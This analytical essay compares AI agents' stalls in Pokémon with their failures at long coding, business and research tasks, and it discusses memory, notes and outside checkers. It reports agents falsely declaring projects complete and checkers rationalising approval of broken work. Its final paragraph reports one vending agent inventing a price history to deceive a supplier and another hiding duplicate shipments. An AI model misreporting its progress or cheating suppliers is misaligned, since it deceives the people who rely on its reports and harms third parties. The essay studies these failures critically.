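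The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives agents from several companies a computer each and a shared chat. They work for hours a day on open-ended goals, and in their first project they raised about $2,000 for charity. Some got stuck much as models do in games. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was broken and published a plea for help, though its own mistakes caused much of the trouble. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no clear reason. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, and the agents were also sharing a chat and struggling to use their screens, so we can't tell from the Village what makes long tasks hard.

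Newer models still struggle with real businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents devise and run their own online companies. In early December 2026 its page listed 15, among them a calculator for truck loads and a printer of funeral programmes. All 15 had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and ten had sold nothing. Many new companies lose money at first, so the losses are weak evidence without a comparison to human founders working on the same terms.

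The research group Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An agent can miss that standard without getting stuck, so the result is better evidence about the quality of the models' work than about stalling.

### Coding agents that finish too soon

Coding agents often fail in the opposite way from the Pokémon agents, by stopping before the job is done. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long coding project to one staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. Anthropic found that its agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code for the next session. According to a summary of the post, later sessions saw that some work existed and declared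 the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them as a user would.

A progress file that lists an untested feature as done is like the Pokémon note "cleared Mt. Moon". Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, a blog post from a company that sells testing tools, argues that nothing forces the next session to check such a file, so that session builds on work that may not function. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped with many features missing after Anthropic asked it to build a copy of the claude.ai website.

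Opus 4.5, which stopped too early on the website, also spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar mansion in Pokémon. It kept going there in large part because the Pokémon harness doesn't let the model stop. Pokémon can therefore show that a model records false progress, but not that the model would quit because of it.

Agents also judge their own work too kindly. In an experiment described in *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request to build a tool for making retro games. Working alone, it produced an application that looked fine at first, but in the game, characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls. A version built with separate planning and checking agents worked but cost more than 20 times as much.

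Opus 4.6 later worked on a music program for more than two hours without losing track of the task, but the checking agent found that the program's record button changed state without recording anything. A feature list gives an agent milestones, as a game's levels do, but the agent can mark them complete itself, whereas in Pokémon the game determines when the player has reached them.

### Does memory loss explain both?

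People usually explain all these failures by comparing the model to a person with anterograde amnesia who relies on notes. One follower of the Claude stream argued that the lack of lasting memory is one of the main reasons language models were more impressive than useful. The comparison fits the basic set-up of coding and vending agents, which also depend on summaries or notes for anything that has left the context window.

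The comparison with amnesia slightly understates the model's limits in one respect, because people with this kind of amnesia can often still learn skills by practice, whereas practice during a run doesn't change an ordinary language model at all. It overstates them in another, because a model with a large context window can keep days of detailed work in context.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the sole cause of the agents' breakdowns. If memory loss were the whole explanation, agents should break down after their memory fills up, and a larger memory should help. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token history filled up, and the correlation was only 0.167.

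That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, so its entry probably comes from a single run. The correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81, so full memory could well have contributed to the failures.

Two other results from the same paper are better evidence that memory loss isn't the only cause. When Backlund and Petersson varied the size of GPT-4o mini's memory, the agents with more memory did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run collapsed within about 18 simulated days, although its memory took 51 days to fill on average, so Sonnet probably still had the supplier's email in memory when it misread the delivery date.

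An agent can therefore fail at a long job in two ways. It can lose something true, which the amnesia comparison explains well, or it can keep something false and fail to check it, which can happen even with a perfect memory. Sonnet's alarmed emails stayed in its history and may have made the next one more likely, much as repeated false goals kept Gemini searching for the Tea. The failure to check is more likely to be the common cause, because it appears in the shop, coding and cave examples.

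Better memory still matters, but models have improved a lot while relying on their context and notes instead of lasting memory. METR's latest time horizons, of up to 27 hours, suggest that memory loss doesn't rule out a full day's work.

### Remedies that help in both places

In April 2026, Anthropic compared the notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 kept while playing Pokémon. The notes differed in both number and kind. Sonnet wrote down what characters told it, while Opus kept advice it could reuse, such as trying every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles because different starting squares lead to different places. Opus also got much further in the same number of steps.

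The two models differ in far more than their notes, so the comparison can't show how much the notes contributed. Anthropic's figures for web research come a little closer to showing this. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online, and the search can overflow the context window. With compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%.

Those gains could come from better searching as well as better summaries. It is more telling that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed. Extra room to continue didn't help a model that failed to carry the right information forward. The three models also ranked in the same order in *Pokémon Red*, though that would happen by chance one time in six.

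Testing the same model with and without a folder for notes gives a cleaner comparison. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4% without the folder and 67.2% with it, which is about a sixth fewer errors. Keeping useless text out of the context also helped. Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter its tools' output. All these numbers come from the company that sells the models, but they support the view that what an agent keeps in its notes and context affects its performance in research as well as in games.

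Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. The company calls this behavior "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it because the same session continued with a shorter history. Anthropic's harness therefore cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps.

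These resets took time and tokens, and anything missing from the handover was lost. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the habit was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The company used ordinary compaction in one continuous session for its later application builds.

The Pokémon stream would probably not have revealed context anxiety, because its early harness cleared the history every 30 actions, long before the context window was full. So a weakness can affect coding agents without showing up in the game. It can also disappear with the next model, which limits how long any prediction based on a stall in the game stays valid.

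Outside checks have helped in both games and real-world tasks when the checker examines the actual result rather than the model's account of it. In Anthropic's application builds, the checking agent clicked through the running program as a user would. Early versions found real faults but then rationalized approving the work, and Anthropic had to revise the instructions several times before the agent was strict enough. The critic on the early Claude stream had failed similarly when it accepted Claude's claim to have beaten Mt. Moon. Once Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic found the checker worth using only for tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone. Hershey eventually dropped the critic from the Pokémon harness too.

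Another remedy is to keep the original record, since compaction and notes both force an agent to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the full log of a job outside the context window, so that the agent can reread what happened before a particular step. Similarly, agents in *NetHack* scored higher when they could search a log of every action. Anthropic reports that its new design starts work faster, but gives no figures on whether agents make fewer mistakes with it. A later post from Anthropic describes a process called "dreaming", in which Claude reorganises its saved memories and corrects errors in them. If it works reliably, it would address the false notes that delayed Claude for weeks in the game.

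### Which way the differences cut

Game and work also differ in ways that make a forecast from Pokémon too gloomy or too hopeful.

| Difference | What it does to a forecast from Pokémon |
|---|---|
| Tests can catch mistakes in code | Makes it too gloomy |
| People can correct the agent | Makes it too gloomy, if they look often enough |
| Much office work is text | Makes it too gloomy |
| Goals at work are vaguer | Makes it too hopeful |
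| Mistakes cost money or hurt other people | Makes it too hopeful |
| Most jobs have no walkthrough | Makes it too hopeful |

A failed test gives a coding agent the kind of evidence that Claude lacked at Mt. Moon. But the agent gets this evidence only if it runs the right test. Agents produced the broken game maker and the silent record button even though they could have tried out their own programs.

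How much a person can help an agent depends on how often they check its notes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent works well for a week on average before it writes down a serious error, which then stalls it for two weeks if nobody intervenes. The agent spends 14 of every 21 days, or two-thirds of its time, acting on a false belief. If someone reviews its notes once a day and catches the error, the belief lasts half a day on average, and the share falls to 0.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 7%. One programmer who uses Opus 4.5 heavily described working this way. The model writes what it knows into files, the programmer reads them and makes small corrections, and the model continues.

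That protection shrinks as agents work with less supervision. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep, wake when an event arrives, do some work and save what they will need next time. Anthropic argues that the latest models are better at checking in with a person when they should. But an agent that checks in only when it detects a problem won't report a false belief it has no reason to doubt. People can also mislead an agent, as customers did in Project Vend.

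Unclear goals make real-world tasks harder than *Pokémon*. A player either has a badge or doesn't, but an agent asked to "build a music program" has to decide what counts as finished. When Anthropic removed the planning agent from its application builds, the coding agent started without a specification and produced a program with fewer features. A model that relies on badges to track its progress could finish *Pokémon* and still have trouble with a request as open-ended as the music program.

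Errors at work can also hurt other people. The September vending runs showed misconduct that Pokémon gives a model little opportunity for. Opus 5.5 invented a price history to get a discount from a new supplier. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments it had received by mistake and recorded the practice in its notes as a policy. A stall wastes the owner's time, but an agent following a note like this can cheat its suppliers for the rest of the year without a stall to alert anyone.
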